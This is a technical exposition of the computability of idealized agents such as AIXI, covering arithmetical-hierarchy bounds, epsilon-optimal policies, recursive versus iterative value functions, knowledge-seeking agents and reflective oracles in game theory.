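Let ν be the mixture ½ρ₀ + ¼ρ₁ + ⅛ρ₂ + …. All the ρᵢ assign the same probabilities to percepts until the agent chooses, so the history contains no information about *i*. The value of β in ν is the total weight of those *i* for which every search succeeds. This is positive if and only if such an *i* exists, which is equivalent to *n* being in A. The value of α is 0. An optimal policy that breaks ties in favor of α therefore chooses β if and only if *n* is in A, so this policy is Σ3-hard.

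Each quantifier comes from a different feature of the problem. The search for *k* is possible because environments need only be lower semicomputable. "For all *t*" comes from the infinite horizon and from discarding histories that end. "There is an *i*" comes from exact optimality, because the agent must prefer β whenever its value is positive, however small.

With a fixed lifetime, only finitely many values of *t* matter, so the remaining quantifiers, "there is an *i*" and "there is a *k*", would merge into a Σ1 condition. Leike and Hutter therefore change the rewards. Now β gives a reward of 1 at every step, while α does so only if a single search for a *k* with S(*n*, *i*, *k*) succeeds. In the mixture, α is as good as β if and only if the search succeeds for every *i*. An agent that breaks ties in favor of α then decides a Π2 set.

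Both proofs depend on the tie-breaking rule. In either environment, a policy that always chooses β is also optimal, and it is computable. The lower bounds for AINU therefore apply to the optimal policy that takes α in ties, not to every optimal policy.

### A universal machine that makes AIXI Π2-hard

AIXI's environment is always ξ, but we can choose the universal machine, and with it the weights in the mixture, to suit the proof. Let A be a Π2 set, so that *n* is in A exactly when ∀*t* ∃*k* S(*n*, *t*, *k*). Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until the first observation of 0. Let *n* be the number of 1s before that 0. If the agent takes α next, it receives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. If it takes β, it receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as the searches for *k* succeed, and the environment ends if one fails.

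The new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ still gives positive weight to every environment, so it is also a universal mixture. Until the agent makes this choice, ν and ξ give every sequence of percepts the same probability, so the history does not change their relative weights, which are 4/5 and 1/5 after rescaling.

If *n* is in A, then in ν the value of β is 1 and that of α is 1/2. This contributes 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5 in favor of β. The ξ part of the mixture may favor α, but by at most 1/5, so β is better by at least 1/5. If *n* is not in A, then β has value 0 in ν, and by the same arithmetic α is better by at least 1/5. (Leike and Hutter do not rescale the weights and get a difference of 1/8, which is also enough.)

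An optimal policy for ξ′ therefore chooses β if and only if *n* is in A. The two values are never close, so no tie can occur at these histories, and the bound holds for every optimal policy. It also holds for every policy whose value is always within 1/9 of the optimum.

With a fixed lifetime, the environment can perform only finitely many searches that matter. The same construction with a single search then gives a weaker bound, Σ1-hardness.

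### Is AIXI limit computable?

According to the abstracts of the 2015 paper and the Leike and Hutter article in *Theoretical Computer Science* (2018), AIXI is not limit computable. The Π2-hardness proof above supports this, because a machine with a halting oracle can compute any limit computable policy but cannot decide every Π2 set. The claim is therefore correct for AIXI with the iterative value, an infinite horizon and a suitably chosen universal machine.

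In the other cases, these bounds leave open whether AIXI is limit computable. With a fixed lifetime, AIXI is Δ3 and, for some machines, Σ1-hard. A Σ1-hard policy can still be limit computable, as the halting problem is. For machines without a special construction, Leike and Hutter prove only that AIXI is not computable, which also does not rule out limit computability.

The journal version does not narrow these gaps. Its preprint has a separate section that repeats the infinite-horizon bounds for the iterative value, Δ4 and Π2-hard. Its main results use the recursive value, for which AIXI is Δ3 and, for some machines, Σ1-hard. These two bounds alone do not rule out that the recursive version of AIXI is limit computable.

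The preprint and Leike's thesis attribute the failure to the difficulty of recognizing ties. This explains why the proof of the upper bound reaches Δ3 and not Δ2, but a proof that AIXI is not limit computable would also have to show that ties that are hard to recognize occur in ξ. For AINU, Leike and Hutter could build an environment with such ties. The mixture ξ includes that environment but also many others, and any small difference in what they contribute to the values of the two actions would break the tie.

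The preprint lists two open questions about ties for the iterative version. One is whether some universal mixture has only finitely many ties. Such a mixture would lower the upper bound from Δ4 to Δ3, because a program could have the tied histories built in, and for every other history a machine with 0″ could estimate the values until one action was clearly best. The other is whether some universal mixture has infinitely many ties. Leike and Hutter write that this would raise the lower bound. However, a hardness proof would also need the ties to occur in a pattern that encodes a harder problem.

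## Which ideal agents can be computed in the limit?

With an infinite horizon and the iterative value, AIXI's upper bound is Δ4, two levels above limit computability. One level comes from detecting exact ties between actions, and the other from a value function that counts only histories that continue forever. In 2015 Leike and Hutter removed both by accepting a small loss and counting rewards that arrive before an environment ends. The resulting version of AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine.

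### Accepting a small loss

A policy is ε-optimal in an environment if, after every history, its value is less than ε below the optimal value.

A program that always picks the action with the higher estimated value may keep switching between two actions forever if their values are exactly equal, even if its estimates converge. For example, if both values are exactly 0.5, the estimates might be 0.52 and 0.49, then 0.499 and 0.503, then 0.5004 and 0.5001.

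A program that tolerates a loss of δ can avoid this by switching actions only when the estimate for another action is higher by more than δ/2. Once all estimates are within δ/8 of their limits, each switch raises the true value by more than δ/4, so the program switches only finitely many times. The value of its final action is within δ/2 of the best.

Small losses at successive steps can add up. Leike and Hutter bound the loss from each choice but do not sum these losses. We can keep the total below ε by tolerating a loss of ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, ε/8 at the third and so on.

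The same method works at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. If the optimal value function is Δn, some ε-optimal policy is also Δn, but the bound for exactly optimal policies is Δn+1.

For AIMU, whose environment never ends, an ordinary program can compute an ε-optimal policy if the discount function is computable. For example, in the two-lever environment, the right choice depends on the output of a program that may run for a very long time. If the discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, rewards from ten steps ahead onwards are worth less than 1/1,000 in total. The agent can therefore run the program for ten steps and pull either lever if the program has not halted.

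Leike and Hutter note that the tolerance ε can also shrink to 0 at any computable rate, for example as 2⁻ᵗ at step *t*, without changing the level of the policy. The policy's value then converges to the optimal value.

No computable policy achieves this convergence in the universal mixture ξ on every history, whichever universal machine we use. The earlier proof that AIXI is not computable also shows this, because in that proof a computable policy's loss does not shrink to 0.

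With a fixed lifetime, AIXI becomes limit computable if its actions only need to come within a given tolerance of the optimal value. With an infinite horizon and the iterative value function, this tolerance lowers the upper bound only to Δ3, and the Π2-hardness proof for AIXI still applies, so limit computability also requires a different value function.

### Counting rewards that come before the end

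The recursive value of a policy after a history h of *t* − 1 steps is

(1/Γₜ) · Σ γₖrₖ · ν(eₜ…eₖ | h),

where the sum runs over all steps *k* ≥ *t* and all percept sequences from step *t* to step *k*. It multiplies each reward by the probability that the history lasts until that reward arrives. The iterative value instead multiplies it by the probability that the history lasts until a much later step *m*, and then lets *m* grow. The name "recursive" refers to an equivalent definition, in which the value now is the expected reward at the next step plus the expected value after it, with suitable weights.

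The earlier example shows the difference. There, α gives a reward of 1 before the environment ends, and β gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. With discount weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sums up to step *m* are as follows.

| Last step *m* | Iterative, α | Iterative, β | Recursive, α | Recursive, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 3 or later | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

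The iterative agent chooses β, even though the alternative has a hundred times as much expected reward. We can replace 0.01 with any smaller positive number, so the iterative agent may give up almost all the reward it could have had.

The sum for α under the iterative value falls from 0.5 to 0. A fall like this cannot happen under the recursive value if rewards are never negative, because including another step only adds terms that are zero or positive. For each *m*, let g(*m*) be the largest sum that any policy achieves up to step *m*, using the probability of the whole series of percepts, including those in h. Then g(*m*) never decreases as *m* grows, and it has computable lower bounds φ(*m*, *k*) that rise to it as *k* grows. The limit of g(*m*) is therefore greater than *q* exactly when

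∃*m* ∃*k* φ(*m*, *k*) > *q*.

This is a Σ1 formula, so the limit is lower semicomputable. To get the optimal value, we divide the limit by Γₜ times the probability of h, which is also lower semicomputable. The quotient is limit computable, so some ε-optimal policy is also limit computable.

Leike and Hutter assume nonnegative rewards for this proof, but limit computability does not require them. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, rewards after step *m* can change the recursive value by at most Γₘ₊₁/Γₜ. A machine with a halting oracle can find an *m* that makes this bound negligible and then estimate the finitely many probabilities up to step *m*. We cannot cut off the iterative value in the same way, because a history that ends after step *m* also loses its earlier rewards.

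### What the end of an environment is worth

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability in a semimeasure as the agent's chance of death. They prove that, under the recursive value, an environment that may end is equivalent to one that never ends but may enter a permanent state with reward 0, in that each policy has the same value in both.

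This makes the agent's behavior depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose one action ends the environment and another brings a reward of 0.5 forever. Their values are 0 and 0.5, so the agent continues. If we subtract 1 from every reward, continuing has value −0.5 and ending still has value 0, so the agent ends the environment. In an environment that cannot end, the same subtraction would lower every policy's value equally, so the optimal policies would stay the same.

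Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI's estimate of the chance that its environment is about to end tends to 0 as it continues to receive percepts, whatever the true chance is. The estimate may stay high for actions that AIXI does not take.

### The levels of the recursive agents

Leike and Hutter give the following bounds under the recursive value. They are the same for an infinite horizon and a fixed lifetime.

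| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AINU | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIXI | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIMU | Δ2 | Δ1 |

The lower bounds again depend on specially built environments and universal machines. The exact level of optimal AIXI is still unsettled. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* states only that AIXI "may be as hard as" Δ3 without an ε-approximation.

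To show that ε-optimal AIXI can be Σ1-hard, Leike and Hutter adapt the environment ν from their Π2-hardness proof. After *n* 1s and a 0, action α still brings a reward of 1/2 forever. After β, ν now runs program *n* on input 0 before producing another percept. If the program halts, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every later step; otherwise, the agent receives nothing more.

The universal mixture is again ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ. If program *n* halts, the ν term makes β better than α by ¼, and the ξ term can reduce that gap by at most ⅛, so β is better by at least ⅛. If program *n* never halts, α is better by at least ⅛ for the same reason.

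A policy that takes the wrong action loses at least 1/8, so it cannot be 1/9-optimal. Every 1/9-optimal policy for ξ′ therefore decides the halting problem, which makes limit computability the best we can hope for in this case.

The original proof does not work for the recursive value because it relies on an endless series of searches. If the thousandth search is the first to fail, β has already earned almost all the reward it would have earned if every search had succeeded.

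### Agents that seek knowledge

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have done. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed agents that explore to gain knowledge and ignore rewards. Leike and Hutter classify two of these agents.

An entropy-seeking agent prefers percepts it cannot predict. Its value is the Shannon entropy of its future percepts, which is the expectation of −log₂ of their probability. An information-seeking agent prefers percepts that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Its value is the expected size of that change, also measured in bits.

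The entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents can behave very differently when there is noise. Suppose one action tosses a coin that the agent already knows to be fair. Another opens a box whose content never changes and is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The result of the toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the content of the box has about 0.47 bits. The entropy-seeking agent tosses the coin and keeps tossing it at every later step. The information-seeking agent opens the box, because it would learn nothing from the toss.

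Both definitions use a normalized version of ξ, which redistributes the probability lost when environments end. In Leike and Hutter's example of what can go wrong without this, two environments are equally likely. After action α, the first returns a 0 with probability 0.1, the second returns a 1 with probability 0.1, and each otherwise ends. After action β, both return a 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end. Only α can reveal which environment the agent is in. In the mixture, α leads to a 0 or a 1 with probability 0.05 each, which contributes about 0.43 bits of entropy, while β contributes 0.5 bits. The entropy-seeking agent therefore chooses β and learns nothing. After normalization, α has an entropy of 1 bit and β has none.

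If the agent looks ahead a finite number of steps, and a program can compute that number from the current step, both values are limit computable. We can approximate them by combining limit computable probabilities through sums, products, quotients and logarithms. Optimal policies are therefore Δ3, and some ε-optimal policies are Δ2.

For a discounted infinite horizon, Leike gives bounds one level higher, Δ4 and Δ3, because these values need not rise as the horizon grows. We can avoid the extra level for at least one definition of discounted entropy-seeking. If the value is the discounted sum of the entropy expected at each step, every term is at most the logarithm of the number of possible percepts. We can then cut off the sum as we did for rewards, so the value is limit computable.

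### Optimal on average

AIXI is optimal relative to its own prior, which does not guarantee good results in its actual environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies two standards that do not depend on a prior. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value tends to 0 in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first *t* steps tends to 0 as *t* grows.

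An agent that loses 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps, meets the weak standard but not the strong one. By step 1,024 its losses total 11, so its average loss is about 0.01 per step. An agent can therefore explore forever and still meet the weak standard, as long as it explores less and less often.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for reasonable discount functions, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal, contrary to Hutter's conjecture.

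No computable agent meets the weak standard either. In the environment that rewards only deviations from a computable policy π, the optimal value is always 1 and the value of π is always 0, so the average loss is 1.

Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp meets the weak standard by adding exploration to AIXI. It uses thresholds εₜ that shrink towards 0 and an effective horizon Hₜ, the number of steps after which at most a fraction εₜ of the discount weight remaining at step *t* is left.

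1. It computes how much information an optimal information-seeking policy would gain within the effective horizon.
2. If this is more than εₜ, it follows that policy for Hₜ steps.
3. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would.

BayesExp is Δ3 because it uses exactly optimal policies. Leike and Hutter replace these with a 2⁻ᵗ-optimal reward-seeking policy and an εₜ/2-optimal information-seeking policy. The resulting agent is limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones.

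Leike and Hutter's proof adapts Lattimore's. When the agent exploits, it has little left to learn, so its value estimates are nearly right and an extra loss of 2⁻ᵗ soon becomes negligible. When it explores, it may lose a lot of reward, so the share of exploration steps has to tend to 0. Roughly, each exploration phase yields information proportional to εₜ, and the total information available is finite. By step *t* there are therefore at most about a constant times 1/εₜ phases, each lasting Hₜ steps. The share of exploration steps tends to 0 if Hₜ/(*t*εₜ) does, which is the condition they impose.

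With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the thresholds εₜ = 1/√*t* satisfy this condition. At step 10,000, εₜ is 0.01 and Hₜ is 7, so the ratio is 0.07, and by step 1,000,000 it falls to 0.01. Some discount functions allow no weakly asymptotically optimal agent, because their effective horizon grows in proportion to *t* or faster.

Comparing the available information with εₜ raises the problem of ties again, since the two may be exactly equal. A margin solves this problem by letting the agent switch at any point between, say, εₜ/2 and εₜ. The agent then needs a slightly more accurate information-seeking policy, but this changes only the constant factor in the count.

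### Utilities other than reward

In December 2025 Wyeth and Hutter generalized AIXI to agents that maximize a utility function over whole histories. The utility function has to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Otherwise there may be no optimal policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* has utility 1 − 1/*t*, then waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing it has utility 0.

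The agent also needs a utility for histories that end. If the missing probability represents death, one can assign any utility to each finite history. Wyeth and Hutter propose instead that the missing probability represents ignorance about what happens next. The agent then considers every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does, and evaluates a policy by its lowest expected utility under these measures. This lowest value is a Choquet integral, a form of integration for probabilities that need not be additive.

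An example from the paper shows how the two interpretations can differ. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has value 1. If ending means death, always taking action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. If ending means ignorance, always taking action 2 has value 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2. The value is higher because the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst possible continuation brings a reward of 1 at every step. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation adds nothing, and the ignorance interpretation gives exactly the recursive value.

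Under the ignorance interpretation, the optimal value is lower semicomputable if the environment is lower semicomputable and the utility function is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable. Much as with nonnegative rewards, this is because a longer history leaves fewer possible continuations, so the utility of the worst one cannot fall. Under the death interpretation, negative rewards can break this property, since a later reward may lower the total.

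Wyeth and Hutter note that their result does not directly improve the level of ε-optimal AIXI, because the proof of that level needs only a limit computable value. Lower bounds are useful elsewhere, for instance in proving the convergence of AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length. They write that ignorance alone does not justify judging a policy by its worst case. They leave utility functions at higher levels of the hierarchy to future work.

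### What remains open

In their 2015 paper on knowledge-seeking, Leike and Hutter asked whether the Δ3 upper bound for optimal knowledge-seeking policies can be lowered, and whether BayesExp is limit computable. They expected the answer to both questions to be no. The limit computable variant is a different agent, so it does not settle the second question. Leike's thesis and the 2017 preprint still describe the status of BayesExp as unknown, and both questions appear to remain open.

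## How does a reflective oracle let an agent reason about agents like itself?

AIXI plans as if its environment were lower semicomputable, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it generally does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI.

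A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that may use the same oracle. An agent with access to it can find out how likely a similar agent is to take each action, though not always which action that agent will take.

### Two players who predict each other

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code.

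If both players could predict each other, no pair of choices would be stable. If the first player chose heads, the second would foresee this and choose tails, but the first would foresee that too and switch to tails. The obvious way to predict an opponent is to run its program, but if both players do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, and neither ever chooses. The economist Ken Binmore observed in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it isn't playing the game itself.

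A halting oracle lets a player predict every ordinary program, but predicting an opponent that also has a halting oracle takes 0″ in general. Giving both players 0″ recreates the problem one jump higher.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same regress for prediction. A machine with a halting oracle can estimate the predictions of Solomonoff's prior, but machines with that oracle also generate new hypotheses that the prior does not cover. Any stronger deterministic oracle leads to the same mismatch.

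Classical game theory solves Matching Pennies with mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. If both players choose heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy. But the theory starts from a list of players and treats them as different in kind from the rest of the world. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted an agent to be able to treat its opponents as an ordinary part of its environment, like rocks or clouds.

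### Questions about probabilities

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also toss coins, with any rational probability of heads, and consult an oracle whose answers may be random. A query consists of such a machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and the answer indicates, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle while it runs.

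Suppose first that M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if its answer to every such query (M, p) is

- 1, if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p;
- 0, if M outputs 1 with probability less than p;
- either 0 or 1, possibly at random, if the probability is exactly p.

An oracle answers each call independently, even when the call repeats an earlier query. Its probability of answering 1 on each query therefore describes it completely.

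The definition is circular, because M's output probabilities may depend on the oracle's answers, and the correct answers depend on those probabilities. The definition sets a condition that all the answers must satisfy together, but gives no procedure for finding them.

### The liar machine

The liar machine L queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. The recursion theorem lets L use its own description.

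No deterministic oracle can be reflective for this query. If it always answers 1, L always outputs 0, which makes 0 the correct answer, and the reverse happens if it always answers 0.

Now let *r* be the probability that the oracle answers 1. L then outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

- If *r* is less than 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. A reflective oracle would then have to answer 1 every time, so *r* would be 1.
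- If *r* is greater than 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability less than 1/2. The oracle would have to answer 0 every time, so *r* would be 0.
- If *r* is 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and any answer is allowed.

So every reflective oracle answers this query with 1 or 0, each with probability 1/2. A different threshold changes these probabilities. If a machine asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/3 and then outputs the opposite of the answer, the same argument shows that it must output 1 with probability exactly 1/3. The oracle therefore answers 1 with probability 2/3.

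Any machine can use the oracle to learn about the liar machine L's probabilities, even though L's output is random. If the query is whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.49, the oracle always answers 1, and if the threshold is 0.51, it always answers 0. But the oracle gives no information about how a particular run of L will turn out, which a diagonal argument would need.

A machine that outputs the *same* bit as the oracle's answer about that machine causes the opposite difficulty, because the oracle can consistently answer 1 every time, answer 0 every time, or toss a fair coin. The definition therefore allows many different reflective oracles.

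### Machines that may never halt

A machine M may also run forever with some probability. A reflective oracle must then answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. For machines that halt with probability 1, these conditions are the same as before.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5. Neither condition applies when p is between 0.3 and 0.5.

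Wyeth and colleagues require a single crossover point *q* in this gap, such that the oracle answers 1 for every *p* below *q* and 0 for every *p* above it. The oracles that Fallenstein and colleagues construct also have this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a looser definition that lets the oracle randomize anywhere in the gap. The rest of this section uses the definition with a crossover point.

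The crossover point turns M's incomplete probabilities into a full distribution, called the completion of M, which gives probability *q* to 1 and 1 − *q* to 0. If *q* is 0.4 in the example, the oracle has in effect divided the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs. If M halts with probability 1, no probability is missing, so the completion is M's own distribution.

A machine can find *q* by binary search. With *q* = 0.4, the first four queries go as follows.

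| p | Answer | *q* lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3/8 | 1 | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 7/16 | 0 | 0.375 and 0.4375 |

Each query halves the interval, so the completion is estimable with the oracle. If the search queries *q* itself, the answer may be random, but *q* is an endpoint of both halves, so the search converges to *q* whichever half it keeps. The search never runs M, so it still works when M does not halt.

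A machine can also sample exactly from the completion, using a method from Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. It runs the binary search and tosses a fair coin at each query. If the coin lands heads, it stops and outputs the oracle's answer; otherwise it continues the search. The answers are the binary digits of *q*, and the machine outputs the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability exactly *q*. This takes two queries on average.

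M can read a string x and output a guess at the next bit. Applying the completion after every string gives a probability measure over infinite sequences, even if M defines only a semimeasure. Unlike Solomonoff's normalization, a reflective oracle can divide the lost probability in any way consistent with its other answers. Wyeth and colleagues note that two machines with the same output probabilities can have different completions.

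*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* criticizes this arbitrariness because the redistributed probability affects a universal mixture in ways unrelated to how simple the hypotheses are. It proposes another oracle, which answers questions only about its own universal predictor. With this oracle, programs that do not halt contribute nothing. However, a machine can make only a limited number of queries, so the agents in that framework plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

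The freedom to complete machines also resolves a more elaborate version of the liar machine. Suppose a machine estimates its own crossover point *q* ever more precisely and halts only if it establishes that *q* differs from 1/2, outputting 0 if *q* is greater and 1 if *q* is less. If *q* did differ from 1/2, the machine would eventually detect this and output the wrong bit with probability 1, which would contradict the value of *q*. So *q* is 1/2, the machine runs forever, and the oracle completes it to a fair coin.

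### A predictor that can predict itself

With completions, a version of Solomonoff induction can belong to its own hypothesis class. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor describe a machine that predicts the next bit after a string x as follows.

1. Pick a random machine, with higher probability for shorter programs, and replace it with its completion.
2. Calculate the probability that this completed machine would have produced x.
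3. Keep the machine with that probability. Otherwise, start again.
4. Run the machine that was kept and output its next bit.

The output has the same distribution as the mixture's prediction. Since the procedure is itself a probabilistic oracle machine, other machines can query the oracle about it.

An environment can always output the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, as Putnam's argument requires. The predictions still converge to the true probabilities in this environment, as they do in every environment that a machine with the oracle can generate. For this to happen, the prediction must be exactly 1/2 from some point on, because whenever it differs from 1/2, the environment outputs the less probable bit with certainty and the prediction is wrong by at least 1/2. When the prediction is exactly 1/2, the environment has to rely on a random answer from the oracle,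 so the prediction can be correct.

### Turning a decision into one query

An agent also has to choose actions. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and a program W that returns an outcome for each. W may toss coins, so it can represent the agent's uncertainty by first drawing one of several hypotheses about the world at random. The agent's utility function u gives every outcome a rational value from 0 to 1.

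Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano define a machine E that runs W once with action 1 and once with action 0. It then tosses a coin and outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

The difference between the utilities lies between −1 and 1, and this formula rescales it to a probability. On average, E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. To decide, the agent only has to submit the query (E, 1/2) and take the action whose number the oracle returns.

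For example, suppose action 0 brings $20 (utility 1) and action 1 brings $15 (utility 0.75). E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is less than 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20.

If both actions brought $20, the probability would be exactly 1/2. The oracle could then answer 0 or 1, and either action would be optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the better of these with the third, and so on.

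Ties between actions raised AIXI's upper bound by a level, but here the agent does not need to detect them. Wyeth and colleagues use the same query for agents with an infinite horizon. If the environment's conditional probabilities and the total discount weight from each step on are both estimable with the oracle, some exactly optimal policy is computable with the same oracle. This is why *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* places the reflective version of AIXI at the same level as the environments it considers.

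### Matching Pennies with an oracle

The world program W can contain other agents. Let heads be action 0 and tails action 1, with utility 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose tails.

For the first player, tails has expected utility s₂ and heads has 1 − s₂. Its machine E₁ therefore outputs 1 with probability

(s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1) / 2 = s₂.

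The second player's expected utility is 1 − s₁ for tails and s₁ for heads, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁. In effect, the first player asks the oracle whether the second is more likely to choose tails, and the second asks whether the first is more likely to choose heads. Each player chooses tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no.

If s₂ were greater than 1/2, the oracle's answer would make the first player choose tails, so s₁ would be 1. E₂ would then never output 1, so the second player would always choose heads and s₂ would be 0. If s₂ were less than 1/2, the same reasoning would give s₂ = 1. Both cases are contradictory, so s₂ is 1/2, which means the second player randomizes. The oracle can randomize that player's choice only if E₂ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so s₁ is also 1/2.

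There is no longer an infinite loop, because neither player runs the other's reasoning. E₁ contains the second player's program, but that program only submits a description of E₂ to the oracle and takes the action the oracle returns. Each player can determine that the other chooses tails with probability 1/2, but neither can exploit this.

When the oracle randomizes, it need not give both answers with equal probability. Suppose the first player's utility for matching on heads is 1/2, and everything else stays the same. The first player's expected utility is then (1 − s₂)/2 for heads and still s₂ for tails. These are equal when s₂ is 1/3, so the second player must now choose tails with probability 1/3. The oracle therefore answers 1 to the second player's query with probability 1/3, although that player's utilities have not changed.

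### Why the players reach a Nash equilibrium

A set of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Equivalently, each player gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected utility against the others' strategies.

A reflective oracle imposes the same condition as a Nash equilibrium. If one of a player's two actions is strictly better, the oracle must always return it. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may return either with any probability. Calls to the oracle are independent, so the players randomize independently, as the definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the reflective condition on the agents' queries.

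The result depends on the agents using causal decision theory, in which each agent considers what would happen if its own action changed while the other programs stayed the same. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets utility 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting is then better by 1/3 whatever the other player does. If cooperation is action 1, E outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, so the agent defects, even against an exact copy of itself.

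*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that also predict their own actions and treat them as evidence about similar agents. Such an agent can cooperate with its copy, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Access to a reflective oracle therefore does not by itself lead to Nash equilibria.

### The oracle selects the equilibrium

Matching Pennies has a single equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or the right side of the road. Each gets utility 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if not. Let right be action 1. Then E₁ outputs 1 with probability s₂, and E₂ outputs 1 with probability s₁. There are three consistent solutions: both always drive on the right, both always drive on the left, or each chooses a side with a fair coin. The first two give each driver utility 1, and the third gives 1/2.

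The drivers' programs are the same in all three cases, so only the oracle determines which solution occurs. In a game with rational payoffs, every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. To construct such an oracle, we fix its answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the remaining answers can then be chosen to make the whole oracle reflective.

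jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, calls this a one-to-one correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria, which is too strong. In a given game, each reflective oracle produces one equilibrium, but many oracles can produce the same one. They may differ, for instance, in how they answer the machine that repeats the oracle's answer about itself.

All players must therefore share one oracle. An oracle that makes drivers keep right gives correct predictions only about drivers who use that oracle. If one driver used it and the other used an oracle that makes drivers keep left, both would expect to be safe, and they would collide. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle for people in general. They suggest the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind.

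*Cooperative Oracles Introduction*, a LessWrong post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposes to choose among reflective oracles by how well the players do. Its example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cooperates with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Any common probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the aim is to select the oracle under which both always cooperate. (These players copy each other instead of maximizing utility, so the outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium.)

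One proposal is to select an oracle that is Pareto optimal for the machines that a computation depends on, meaning that no other oracle would make one of these machines better off without making another worse off. If all machines were considered, every oracle would pass this test, because for every machine with a utility function there is another with the opposite one. Under the restriction, a bystander who wants both players to defect has no influence, because neither player queries the oracle about the bystander.

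### Why reflective oracles exist

All of this depends on an oracle that meets the reflective condition on all queries at once. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that one exists, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The oracle's answers determine the output probabilities of all machines, and these probabilities determine which answers are allowed. A fixed point is a set of answers allowed by the probabilities it produces.

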